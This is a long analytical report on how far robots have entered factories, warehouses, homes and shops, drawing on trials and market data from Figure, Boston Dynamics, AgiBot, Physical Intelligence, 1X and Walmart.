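Figure, a Californian start-up, tested its humanoid on a more demanding job at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot took sheet-metal parts from a rack and set them on a welding fixture, where ordinary robot arms welded them. Factories have long left this kind of work to people, because the parts don't sit in exactly the same place in the rack each time. Loading the fixture also requires much more precision than loading a conveyor, since each part has to land within about five millimetres of the right position.

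In November 2025 Figure reported that over 11 months its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts for over 30,000 cars. They averaged about 72 parts an hour, which is 56% of Figure's target of three parts every 84 seconds, or about 129 an hour. Early tests or stoppages on the production line may account for part of the gap.

Figure also set targets of more than 99% correct placements and no human interventions in a shift. It didn't publish a full record of how often its robots met these targets, or of how many engineers were on hand. The number of robots is also uncertain, though BMW told Fortune in April 2025 that only one worked at the plant at a time. If that stayed true, the whole trial amounted to about 31 weeks of one person's working hours.

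Figure said the forearm failed most often during the trial, and redesigned it for its next model. The trial also showed that a humanoid can feed parts to a real production line for months, which is better evidence than a demonstration video. But BMW has not published what the robot cost per part, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether it was cheaper than a person or a second robot arm with a camera.

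### Fifty million boxes without legs

Stretch, a robot from Boston Dynamics, has done far more work than either humanoid. It has one large arm with a suction gripper, mounted on a wheeled base. Its only job is to drive into a trailer or shipping container, find the boxes with cameras, and move them one at a time onto a conveyor.

Stretch robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes and now handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). At that rate, the fleet unloads as many boxes in 21 hours as Digit moved totes during its entire reported time at Flowery Branch. Boston Dynamics doesn't give the fleet's size, but it is much bigger than three robots, so this compares the scale of use rather than the speed of each machine. Customers include DHL, Maersk, Gap and Puma.

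This success weakens the argument that a robot needs a human shape to work in an existing building. Stretch works in ordinary, unmodified trailers, where the boxes vary in size and often shift on the road. Its designers left out legs, fingers and a second arm because unloading boxes doesn't require them. The job is also common, heavy and unpleasant, particularly in a hot container, so one design can have many buyers.

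Even Stretch has not replaced much labour. If a person unloads 300 boxes an hour, 800,000 boxes a week is full-time work for about 67 people. The true number could be half or twice that, but it would still be a tiny share of the warehouse workforce. A specialised robot can work well in a controlled setting years before it visibly affects employment there.

### AgiBot and UBTech in Chinese factories

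Chinese companies make nearly all the world's humanoids, and some have begun to publish results from factories. AgiBot, the Shanghai company that ships the most humanoids, ran eight robots around the clock from 23 to 28 June 2026 on a tablet production line owned by Longcheer, an electronics manufacturer in Nanchang. The robots loaded, unloaded and moved parts to within a millimetre, and sorted good products from faulty ones without a mistake, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026).

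The figures come from AgiBot, which called the test a prototype validation. Eight robots working for six full days would total about 1,150 hours, nearly as many as Figure reported at BMW in 11 months. But AgiBot did not say how many tablets the robots handled, how fast a person would do the same work or how many times staff had to step in. Six days is also too short to show how soon the joints wear out, even with a perfect score.

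AgiBot took about four months to get the first workstation running, and one to two weeks to copy it to others. Many conventional robots take no longer than four months to install, which casts doubt on the idea that a humanoid can start work straight away in a place built for people. The later workstations were quick to set up because they repeated the same task in the same conditions. Factories usually offer this repetition, and AgiBot's robots depend on it as older robots do.

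Other tests have been equally narrow. According to Nexithon, PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error and cut the time to process a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9. Results like these suggest that humanoids can be quick when a factory chooses the task carefully, but they don't show that one robot can move between tasks.

UBTech, a company listed in Hong Kong, sells mainly to car and electronics manufacturers. According to Counterpoint Research, it delivered about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and raised its 2026 forecast for its industrial Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. In September it opened a factory in Liuzhou that can make more than 10,000 robots a year. Its wheeled humanoids unload pallets and refill parts bins there, beside driverless carts and forklifts.

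When the plant opened, UBTech had confirmed its planned rate of one robot every ten minutes only in a simulation. Le Fil Robotique doubts that orders will grow and the robots' software will become more reliable fast enough to use this capacity. The factory's size and the number of deliveries don't show how much work UBTech's robots do for the car makers that buy them, because the sales figures don't distinguish robots taken for a trial from robots given regular jobs.

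AgiBot is also worried about demand. Zhan Kun, who runs its supply chain, told China Daily that its suppliers can already build the robots in volume, and that the main obstacle is finding commercially viable uses. In *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), industry executives say the machines still struggle with tasks that require intuition or departing from a programmed routine. Factories can avoid such tasks more easily than homes can, but these are also the tasks factories still employ people to do.

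### Who buys humanoids

Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Another 16,000 in the third quarter brought the year's total to over 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). For comparison, factories installed more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2025.

Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one research firm's count of 19,100 robots shipped worldwide in the first half of the year and a Chinese industry alliance's count of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that another Chinese industry body put the country's shipments above 40,000. The counts probably differ in whether they include small or wheeled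 robots. All the counts show shipments growing fast, but none is precise, since the highest is more than double the lowest.

Who buys the robots matters more for physical labour, and there is more disagreement about it. By Counterpoint's figures, more than 60% of shipments in the first half went to entertainment, performance, research and data production. Another 19% went to guiding and serving the public, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, so factories and warehouses received about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places.

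Helen Fang, an analyst at the bank HSBC, puts the factory share far higher. After visiting Chinese suppliers in August, she estimated that about 50% of demand came from factories, 30% from government and private programmes and 20% from exhibitions and demonstrations, Nexithon reports.

The two accounts can't both be right if they describe the number of robots shipped. Factories and warehouses received about 4,000 robots in the first half, so they would have needed 15,000 of the 16,000 shipped in the third quarter to reach half of the 38,000. That would leave almost none for the parks and shops that Counterpoint says drove the growth. Fang covers only China, but this hardly matters, because Chinese companies made 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), and most of the machines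 seem to stay in the country.

Fang may have meant orders for future delivery, or spending rather than units. An industrial humanoid costs much more than the small models that dance at events, so factories could account for half the spending with far fewer than half the robots. Some robots that record training data for factory jobs might also count as factory demand in her estimate and as data production in Counterpoint's. Counterpoint's figures are better evidence for the number of robots delivered, because they come from tracking shipments by use rather than from visits to companies that want to sell to factories.

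Counterpoint's forecasts have been less reliable. In *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, it predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of installations in 2027. Their share was about 18% in the first half of 2026, so it would have to quadruple within a year or so for the forecast to be right.

### Robots shipped and robots at work

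Alex Zhou, founder of the Chinese company LinkerBot, told Bloomberg in October 2026 that about 20,000 humanoids had been installed worldwide in the previous year. He thought only a few thousand were actually working and buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment. IDC (2026), a market research firm, similarly counted more than 18,000 shipments in 2025 and found that over 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

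Robots used for data collection can even increase the demand for labour. Developers need recordings of robots doing tasks, and people often make these by steering the robots by remote control, repeating the same movement hundreds of times. Each robot in a data-collection centre needs an operator and produces only data for sale. If the data lead to better robots, those robots will displace workers later, perhaps in a different country.

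Shipments are a poor test of whether robots reach controlled settings first. In the first half of 2026, slightly more humanoids were shipped to guide and serve the public than to work in factories and warehouses combined. But a robot that greets visitors to a shopping centre may be there because it attracts attention, while Digit and the Figure robots did jobs that somebody would otherwise have had to do.

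A better measure would be the hours humanoids spend on paid work without help, multiplied by their speed relative to a person. No company publishes all of this data, but the little that Agility and Figure have released suggests that in each company's best-known trial, its robots replaced less than a year of one full-time employee's work.

### Tesla's delay

Tesla has the most ambitious plans for industrial humanoids and has had to postpone them. In October 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said it would deliver its Optimus robot to outside customers around the end of 2027. The first robots would do dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that the company still had to improve the robot's hands, durability and AI.

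Musk said Optimus's fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but able to survive constant wear, since a robot's skin doesn't heal. He also wants to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. Durability affects the cost of a robot's labour. A $20,000 robot that lasts five years costs about $330 a month, whereas one that lasts six months costs more than $3,300 a month before any repairs.

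Tesla has installed most of a production line in California designed to make a million humanoid robots a year, but expects to need at least another year to reach that rate because parts of the design are still changing. It also lacks training data. Its cars record how people drive, but it has no comparable fleet of robots at work. It plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. If it does, many of its first humanoids will go there rather than to factory jobs.

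## General-purpose robots in private homes

Robots reached private homes long before humanoids reached warehouses. The American company iRobot launched the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, in 2002 and has since sold more than 50 million home robots. That is ten times the number of industrial robots now in use, although many of those home robots have worn out. General-purpose household robots, which would tidy rooms, wash up and fold clothes, are at a much earlier stage. The best ones can do some of these jobs in homes that were not in their training data, but they still fail often, and companies are only beginning to sell them.

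### Why the vacuum cleaner succeeded

Vacuuming is an unusually easy household job for a robot because floors are flat and similar from one home to the next, and the robot never has to pick up an object. The first Roombas cleaned without a map. They drove until they bumped into something, then turned and set off in another direction, and after enough crossings they had covered most of the room. Sensors underneath stopped them at the top of the stairs.

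Mistakes also do little harm. A Roomba is too light and slow to do much damage when it hits a chair leg. If it misses a corner, it will probably clean it on its next run, and if it gets stuck under the sofa, the owner can pull it out. A robot that cleans 90% of the floor is useful, but nobody would keep one that dropped 10% of the glasses it put away.

Narrow robots of this sort can work in homes their designers have never visited. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites the Roomba among several machines that can do this because their designers limited them to a few basic actions and built in assumptions about the task. The owner also helps by picking up socks and cables before the robot starts. This is Simon's idea of simplifying the environment, except that the customer does the work unpaid.

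The inside of a washing machine or dishwasher is a small controlled space within an uncontrolled home, because the manufacturer determines the water, heat and movement. People still have to load and empty these machines, which is the work general-purpose robots are supposed to take over. To empty a dishwasher, a robot has to recognise a wet glass, grip it without breaking it, work out which cupboard it belongs in and open a door it has no record of.

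### From camera images to movement

Robot foundation models are the main attempt to solve this problem. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, released in April 2025, is a good example because Black and colleagues describe its training in detail. It controls a wheeled robot with two arms, simple two-fingered grippers, a torso that moves up and down, and four cameras.

Training begins with a vision-language model, a neural network that has already learned from pictures and text on the web to describe images and answer questions about them. It can tell a sponge from a plate, but it can't control a robot.

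The developers then add demonstrations, in which people steer robots through household tasks while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and movements. Annotators label each stretch of the recording with a short description such as "pick up the pillow". Physical Intelligence collected about 400 hours of this data with mobile robots in about 100 homes.

Those 400 hours supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from robot arms fixed to surfaces in other homes, various robots in laboratories, and web images with captions or questions. Fixed arms are lighter and easier to transport than a mobile robot, so the company could record them in a wider range of homes.

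For each robot example, the network receives the images, the joint positions and an instruction, and predicts the movement that followed in the recording. The training software compares the prediction with the real movement and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. It made 280,000 rounds of adjustments on the full mixture, then 80,000 more that concentrated on household work. The later rounds also used recordings of experts telling a robot each step of a job as it worked.

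Once trained, the model works in two stages. Given a task such as "clean the bedroom", it first writes down the next step in words and then chooses a movement for that step. In simplified form:

probability of a step and a movement = (probability of the step, given the images and the task) × (probability of the movement, given the images and the step)

A smaller network called the action expert produces the movement, using a method called flow matching. Suppose an operator moved one joint to 30 degrees in a recording. During training, the software picks a random number, say 80, and mixes it with the true value. An equal mixture gives 55. The network receives the 55 along with the images and the step, and learns to predict the gap between the random number and the true one, which is 50. When the robot is working, there is no true value, so the software starts from a random number, such as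 80, and subtracts a tenth of the predicted gap ten times, which should bring it to about 30.

Choosing an angle by starting from a random number avoids a problem with averages. If half the operators reached to the left of a cup and half to the right, a network that learned the average movement would knock the cup over. The random number lets the model produce one movement or the other.

The action expert does this for all 18 or 19 numbers that control the robot, at 50 moments over the next second. Simple controllers then drive the motors towards those targets, and the cycle repeats with new images. If somebody moves the pillow, the next set of movements can allow for it, whereas the welding arm in a car plant would carry on. But π0.5 has no separate software to plan a path or check for collisions, so avoiding the bedside lamp depends entirely on what the network has learned.

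### The π0.5 experiment

Physical Intelligence trained versions of its π0.5 model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations to find out how many homes a model has to learn from before it can work in a new one. The researchers gave each version the same number of distinct examples, so adding locations increased the variety of the data but not the amount. They then tested every version in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data.

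The robots had to put dishes in a sink, put an item in a drawer, put laundry in a basket and make a bed. Researchers awarded points for each part of a job. With four dishes, for instance, a robot could earn up to eight points, one for picking up each dish and another for placing it in the sink.

Scores generally rose with the number of training locations. The researchers also trained a comparison model on data from the test homes themselves, which shows roughly how well the robot could do in a familiar home. The model trained on 104 other locations did about as well. Models trained only on the mobile-robot recordings, without the data from other robots and the web images, did much worse, even when the recordings included the test homes.

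In a related test, the robot had to find one named object among five and put it in a drawer or a sink. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) gives the results for the full model and for versions that lacked part of the training data:

| Training data | Success with familiar kinds of object | Success with unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 83% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 82% | 74% |
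| Without laboratory robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The unfamiliar objects included a funnel, a pill bottle and a pair of safety goggles. No robot recording contained such objects, but pictures on the web do, which probably explains why removing the web data worsened only the results for unfamiliar objects. The full model scored higher with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones, but this means little because the two sets of trials used different objects and only the trials with familiar objects included the sink.

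The last test took place in the kitchens and bedrooms of three real homes. Each job typically took two to five minutes. Black and colleagues report that the robots succeeded consistently and scored about as well as they had in the mock rooms.

These scores give credit for unfinished work, so they make the robot look more reliable than it would seem to its owner. A robot that gets each dish into the sink 85% of the time would average about 85% on that part of the score. But if each attempt is independent, it would get all four dishes into the sink only 52% of the time, and somebody would have to finish the job the rest of the time.

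The comparison with the model trained in the test homes suggests that, for simple tidying, the unfamiliarity of a new home is no longer the main obstacle. Most of the remaining failures would happen in a familiar home too. Some came from stiff cabinets or unusual drawer handles. In others, the robot's arm blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, or the robot opened and closed the same drawer several times. A factory can prevent many of these failures by choosing its furniture, but training in more homes may not prevent them.

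### Newer models

In April 2026 Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a model with about 5 billion parameters. Earlier models mostly imitated good demonstrations, because a network trained on a mixture of good and bad ones tends to produce something in between. The developers of π0.7 used the bad ones as well, and labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). When the robot is working, the software sets these labels to high speed, a quality of 5 and no mistakes, and the network produces movements like those in the best recordings.

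Another network turns the next step into a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, such as a gripper closed around a fridge handle. The picture shows where and how to grip the handle, which the instruction "open the fridge door" does not specify.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They found that it followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than the company's earlier models did. It also folded a T-shirt with a pair of large industrial arms for which the company had no laundry data, and did about as well as expert human operators on their first attempts with the same arms.

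The test that attracted the most attention involved an air fryer. According to Live in the Future's *It Cooked a Sweet Potato*, the training data contained only two recordings of a robot with an air fryer, and neither showed any cooking. π0.7 still loaded a sweet potato into one, with a person coaching it step by step. The researchers could then use the coaching to train the part of the system that chooses the steps, so that the robot could do the job alone. The robot did apply its training to a new task, but an owner who has to coach it through each step doesn't save much time.

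In September 2026, Figure, whose humanoids loaded parts at BMW, reported a stricter test in which robots running its Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. The tasks were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026).

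A 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes is impressive as research but would be frustrating in a product. If a household gave the robot three such jobs a day, it would finish all three on about one day in six. Figure reported this result itself, and Physical Intelligence likewise reported its own results for π0.5 and π0.7. Each company chose its own tasks and homes, so the scores can't be compared, and outside researchers might choose harder jobs.

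Physical Intelligence now sells access to its models, mainly to companies that deploy robots. It invites these companies to upload their own recordings, which it uses to adapt the model to their robots and tasks (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Few families would record training data in their kitchen, so a household robot has to work well from the start or learn from data recorded in other people's homes.

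### The dispute over data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots have far too little data to improve as quickly as chatbots did. In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He calls the shortfall in robot data the "100,000-year data gap".

A hundred thousand years is about 876 million hours, roughly two million times the 400 hours that Physical Intelligence recorded with mobile robots for π0.5. If 10,000 household robots each recorded four hours of useful work a day, they would need 60 years to record 876 million hours.

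Hours of reading and hours of robot work are not really comparable, though, because in one second a person reads about four words, while a robot records images from several cameras and dozens of joint positions. Much of the robot's data is repetitive, so nobody knows how many hours of it are worth an hour of text. Robot models also start with some knowledge. π0.5 began with a network that had already learned from the web what a pillow looks like, and it needed only a modest amount of robot data to match a model trained in the test homes. The gap is probably much smaller than Goldberg's number, at least for simple tidying.

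Goldberg doesn't conclude that useful robots are a lifetime away. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they work. His examples are Waymo's driverless cars and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. On this view, useful robots would reach warehouses first, because a parcel-sorting robot can pay for itself while it gathers data.

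Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the household robot maker iRobot, also objects that developers are collecting the wrong kind of data. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that skilled use of the hands depends on touch, which videos of people at work don't record. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long as usual to pick up and light a match, despite being able to see what they were doing.

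He also argues that earlier successes in speech and image recognition depended on decades of work on how to capture sound and pictures. Engineers have no comparable body of work on touch. If he is right, robots trained on another million hours of video would still be clumsy with buttons, keys and anything hidden inside a cupboard.

Robot developers respond that results keep improving as they add data. π0.5 did better with each large increase in the number of homes in its training data. Figure's model completed 56% of the household trials when trained with the company's dataset of human behaviour, while the same kind of model trained without it completed only 9%. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a plan to collect such data on a huge scale with Brookfield, a property investor that owns more than 100,000 residential units. The company says its robots learned to find their way through cluttered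 rooms from video filmed from a person's point of view, with no robot data for the task.

This is a strong reply to Goldberg, because people are far more numerous than robots and can record themselves cheaply. It is a weaker reply to Brooks, because a robot can fold towels and duvets without sensing exactly how hard it is gripping. π0.7 is stronger evidence against his view, because it peels cucumbers and makes espresso with two-fingered grippers, using camera images and joint positions rather than touch readings. Evidently, at least some tasks that people do partly by touch can be done by sight.

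Manufacturers are adding touch sensors to their robots. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* lists fingertip sensors among the model's inputs, and *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes the touch-sensing hands of NEO, a rival household robot. Amazon's Vulcan already uses touch to push goods aside on a crowded shelf. Brooks may therefore be right that touch is valuable but have overestimated how long robots will lack it. Collecting enough touch data would still take time, since ordinary video doesn't record it.

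More data may also improve reliability less than versatility. In the π0.5 trials, the final model did about as well as one trained in the test homes, so data from more homes could add little on those four tasks. Robots need to make fewer mistakes on jobs they can already do, and practising those jobs may help more than training in more homes. Researchers interviewed by *MIT Technology Review* in October 2026 named both data and reliability as obstacles to general-purpose humanoids, according to Newsroom America.

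### What NEO's buyers get

NEO is the most prominent attempt to sell a humanoid to households. Its maker, 1X, has Norwegian roots and is now based in California. The robot is about 168 centimetres tall, has a soft body, moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge. Merritt (2026) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that it costs $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months. Renting one for 40 months would cost about as much as buying it.

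1X has promised that its NEO robot will be able to open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day. According to The Robot Report, owners can book a session with a 1X employee, who steers the robot remotely through a chore it can't yet do. The recordings give 1X training data from real homes.

A remote human operator can't make up for a robot's slow hardware. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried NEO in October 2025, an operator controlled it throughout, and it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A person in the kitchen could have done it in a few seconds. NEO's software and hands have changed since then, so the test is a poor guide to its present speed.

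Remote operators could also be expensive. If an operator costs 1X $25 an hour, the $499 monthly fee would pay for only 20 hours of help, about 40 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot. 1X can charge a fixed fee only if customers book few sessions, operators' wages are low or the AI soon takes over most of the work. It could also treat the wages as a cost of collecting data, but then investors would be paying for part of each household's chores.

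Remote operation changes who does the housework more than how much of it people do. A family that replaced its cleaner with a NEO under constant remote control would still be employing someone, perhaps in a city with lower wages. The cleaner would lose the job, as they would if the robot worked alone. Labour statistics might show the job moving from domestic service to a technology company.

The arrangement also lets a stranger look around the customer's home. As safeguards, 1X lets owners schedule the sessions and mark rooms as "no-go" zones, and the software can blur people's faces. Blurring faces still leaves letters on a table, medicine by a bed and the layout of the house in view, and the owner has to trust 1X to enforce the limits. Mielnik (2026) notes the concern about privacy in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, an article in the Polish magazine Chip.

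Stricter privacy also makes NEO less useful. It can't make the bed if it isn't allowed in the bedroom, and 1X can't improve its model with recordings it isn't allowed to keep. A company that buys a robot for its warehouse also has to consider its workers' privacy, but it controls the site and can give permission for the whole building at once.

### Have the deliveries begun?

1X opened orders for its home robot in October 2025. It promised the first deliveries to American homes in 2026 and planned to sell in other countries from 2027. The timetable surprised some people in the industry. Sifted reported that investors and founders had thought it would take years to make robots safe enough for an unstructured home.

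1X has a factory in Hayward, California, where it aims to build 10,000 robots in the first year. The first machines went to its own laboratories and testing programmes rather than to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that, after production began, 1X said the first private customers would receive their robots by the end of 2026. Mielnik gave the same date in July.

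As of early December 2026, there is no good evidence that a paying household has received a NEO, and 1X has less than four weeks left to keep its promise. Some headlines have suggested otherwise. On 25 October the Russian magazine Computerra (2026) announced that humanoids had finally come to people's flats, but it based this on NEO being on sale and controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset, which does not show that any had been delivered.

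A few deliveries before Christmas would be little evidence of how much housework NEO can do. Better evidence would be the number of hours it works without an operator and the share of customers who keep paying after six months. 1X says its newest AI, the 1X World Model, lets NEO ["generate and execute actions across countless scenarios"]. A success rate for whole chores in customers' homes would test that claim.

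### The case for starting in homes

Bernt Børnich, who founded and runs 1X, argues that household robots needn't wait until factory robots have matured. He says robots learn faster in homes because homes are more varied, even though that variety also makes homes harder for robots to work in. A robot that moves the same plastic crate all day soon stops recording anything new. In a home, it encounters different cups, drawers, carpets, pets and lighting, and these change from one home to the next.

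In the π0.5 experiment, Physical Intelligence kept the amount of mobile-robot data the same but collected it from more places, and the results improved. Data from fixed arms in other homes also helped more than data from laboratory robots. A robot should therefore learn more about kitchens from a thousand hours of data spread across a hundred kitchens than from a thousand hours in one.

A company can collect data from homes without selling robots to the people who live there. Physical Intelligence had recordings from about 100 homes before it had any household product, and Figure plans to use recordings of people in Brookfield's properties. Customers are a cheap source of data only if they put up with a robot that often needs help. eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* describes early buyers, who will pay $20,000 each, as people who will help train the next generation of AI assistants.

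Besides handling variety, a robot has to work quickly and reliably. Physical Intelligence has improved both speed and success rates with reinforcement learning, in which a robot repeats a task and training reinforces whatever worked. The company later trained π0.7 on the espresso, box-folding and laundry data from those experiments. Factories suit this method because a robot can repeat a task thousands of times a day, success is easy to measure and staff can reset the machine. A robot might learn to handle many situations in homes and to be dependable in factories, in which case a company would want data from both.

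Børnich could be right that robots learn best in homes and still be wrong about where they will first do much useful work. Homes could be a poor market because he needs the robots to improve quickly enough to keep customers, whereas a company that sells to warehouses can survive on a machine that does one job well.

### Ten thousand robots for EQT's companies

1X is also looking for customers outside the home. In December 2025 it announced an agreement with EQT, a Swedish investment firm that owns stakes in about 300 companies. 1X said the two shared an "intent" to place up to 10,000 humanoids with those companies between 2026 and 2030. It listed logistics, warehousing, manufacturing, facility operations and healthcare as the main uses, and planned to begin with pilots in the United States in 2026.

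The agreement does not oblige anybody to take a robot, and each company will decide whether to use NEO and on what terms. Ted Persson, a partner at EQT Ventures, told Axios that the agreement was "not a financial investment or a deployment commitment" (*Private equity giant EQT discusses its humanoid robot rollout*, 2025). EQT Ventures has owned part of 1X since 2023 and gains if the robots sell well, so its interest in them is weaker evidence of demand than an order from an unconnected company would be.

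Even the full 10,000 robots would be a small addition to the workforce of EQT's companies, which employ roughly 700,000 people, or 70 for every robot. Spread over five years, the order would average 2,000 robots a year, about a fifth of the output 1X is aiming for in its factory's first year, so 1X would still have to find most of its buyers elsewhere.

The agreement fits the timing claim better than it fits 1X's original sales pitch. 1X designed its robot for the home and argues that homes are the best place to train it, yet within two months of opening household orders it listed warehouses and factories among its most promising customers. That may be a sensible hedge, since one business can order hundreds of robots at a time.

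## Robots in shops and restaurants

Shops and restaurants are open to the public, but they have wage bills that a robot could reduce, so they should be easier to sell robots to than households. But so far, the shop robots that handle goods have mostly worked where customers can't reach them, such as behind a drinks fridge or inside a closed pharmacy.

### Why a shop is harder than its warehouse

A robot can find a bottle of shampoo more easily in a warehouse than in a shop. Warehouse software records where each item goes, and only trained staff can move it. In a shop, customers pick the bottle up and leave it on the wrong shelf or steal it, so the stock records are soon wrong. People and trolleys also block the aisles, and a shop, unlike a warehouse, can't keep untrained people away from its robots.

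Shop shelves are arranged for human eyes and hands. Packages stand in tight rows with their labels facing forward, and an employee who restocks milk pulls the old cartons to the front and puts the new ones behind. A robot would have to reach past one product to place another. Amazon's Vulcan robot has trouble with crowded shelves even in a warehouse.

Shop work consists of many short tasks. In half an hour, a convenience store employee might serve customers, heat a meal, accept a parcel and refill the coffee machine. A robot that could do only one of those tasks would stand idle for most of the day.

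Humanoid makers hope to sell a robot that can do all these jobs. In November 2026 AgiBot put six of its G2 robots through a livestreamed 24-hour demonstration in a convenience store, with tasks from stocking shelves to preparing food, according to Vending Times' *Agibot puts six robots through 24-hour convenience store test* (2026). The same week, 人民網日本語版's *エンボディドAIロボットが上海のコンビニで「試験勤務」* (2026) described a Shanghai trial in which a robot had to pick up a steamed bun with tongs, open a paper bag and put the bun inside. A small convenience store often has only two or three people on duty. Six robots would have to cost far less than those people or do much more work, and a one-day demonstration can't show whether they would do either.

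Some retailers are automating the warehouses behind their shops instead. Aeon, Japan's largest retailer, opened a logistics centre in October 2026 with more than 90 robots and 39 fewer workers, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. The 39 jobs are a very small number compared with the growth in Aeon's total workforce that year, which was more than 11,000 and probably had little to do with the robots.

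### Walmart's shelf scanners

Walmart ran the best-known trial of robots among shoppers. Fortune (2018) reported that the company was testing machines from Bossa Nova Robotics in 50 American stores in 2018 to see if they could monitor stock more cheaply than employees. The robot, about six feet tall, drove itself along the aisles and used cameras to find empty shelf space and wrong prices, but it did not handle the goods.

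Walmart had Bossa Nova's shelf-scanning robots in 350 stores by January 2020 and planned to have them in 1,000 by the end of the year, according to Retail Dive. It ended the contract that November, when Bossa Nova had about 500 robots in Walmart's more than 4,700 stores, according to Chain Store Age's *Walmart decides against using robots for shelf scanning*.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported that Walmart had found people could get results similar to those of its shelf-scanning robots. There was also some concern about how shoppers reacted to the robots, according to CBS News' *Walmart laying off shelf-scanning robots to let humans do the work*.

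The growth of online shopping had made employees a cheaper source of stock information than robots. Retail TouchPoints' *WSJ* (2020) explains that more employees were walking the aisles to collect online orders, and they produced new data on stock problems as they went. An employee who goes to fetch a tin of soup and finds an empty shelf has identified the problem without a robot, at almost no extra cost.

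Bossa Nova's founder, Sarjoun Skaff, defended the technology in Fierce Electronics' *Walmart fires store robots, but Bossa Nova remains bullish*, saying that the robots had "excelled in more than 500 of the world's most challenging stores" and that the company's AI worked just as well with fixed cameras. He may have been right on both points, but if fixed cameras work just as well, that is a reason not to buy the robot, because they don't have to navigate around obstacles such as pushchairs.

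The robots can't have affected staffing much. Walmart said they were there to help employees rather than replace them, and people still had to fill the gaps the robots found. If each robot saved two hours of checking a day, all 500 would have replaced 125 eight-hour shifts a day, in a company with about 1.5 million American employees. More jobs were lost at Bossa Nova, which laid off half its staff.

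Other retailers continued with shelf scanning. BJ's Wholesale Club, an American chain of more than 230 large stores, decided in 2023 to put a scanning robot called Tally in all of them. Sam's Club, which Walmart owns, had by then attached scanning towers to nearly 600 robots that already cleaned its floors. This spreads the cost of each robot over two jobs, and the robot is still useful for cleaning if the scans don't help.

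These robots photograph the shelves, and software compares the pictures with the planned layout and prices. Employees then get a list of gaps to fill and labels to change. The main benefit may be higher sales rather than a lower wage bill. Suppose a shop takes $100,000 a day and sells 0.5% more because it finds gaps sooner. At a gross margin of 25%, it earns an extra $125 a day, roughly the cost of five or six hours of an employee's time. The shop may also need slightly more labour, because the robot finds work that nobody was doing.

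### Restocking drinks from Manila

In August 2022, the Japanese company Telexistence announced that it would install restocking robots in 300 FamilyMart convenience stores. It offered the robots as a service rather than selling them (Oitzman, 2022, *Restocking robots deployed in 300 Japanese convenience stores*).

Telexistence's robot works in the cold space behind the drinks fridge, where employees load bottles from the back. It has an arm and a camera, and it runs on a rail between the storage shelves and the fridge. A program scans the customer-facing shelves, and the robot can move up to 1,000 containers a day, according to *One Cool Robot*. Customers take bottles from the front, so they can't get in the robot's way. The robot's workspace is a small controlled area inside an open setting, like the inside of a dishwasher in a home.

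The robot still needs human operators. Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines* quotes a report by the news site Rest of World that about 60 employees of a company called Astro Robotics watched the machines around the clock from an office in Manila. If a robot dropped a can, an operator could put on a virtual-reality headset and pick it up with joysticks. Slashdot's post on the same report adds that the operators stepped in about 4% of the time and earned $250 to $315 a month. The operators were also training the AI meant to replace them.

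Someone has to be available whenever a can falls, even though an intervention rate of 4% makes the robots seem almost independent. Sixty people working 40 hours a week provide 2,400 hours, or about 69 minutes a day for each of the just over 300 stores that Rest of World counted.
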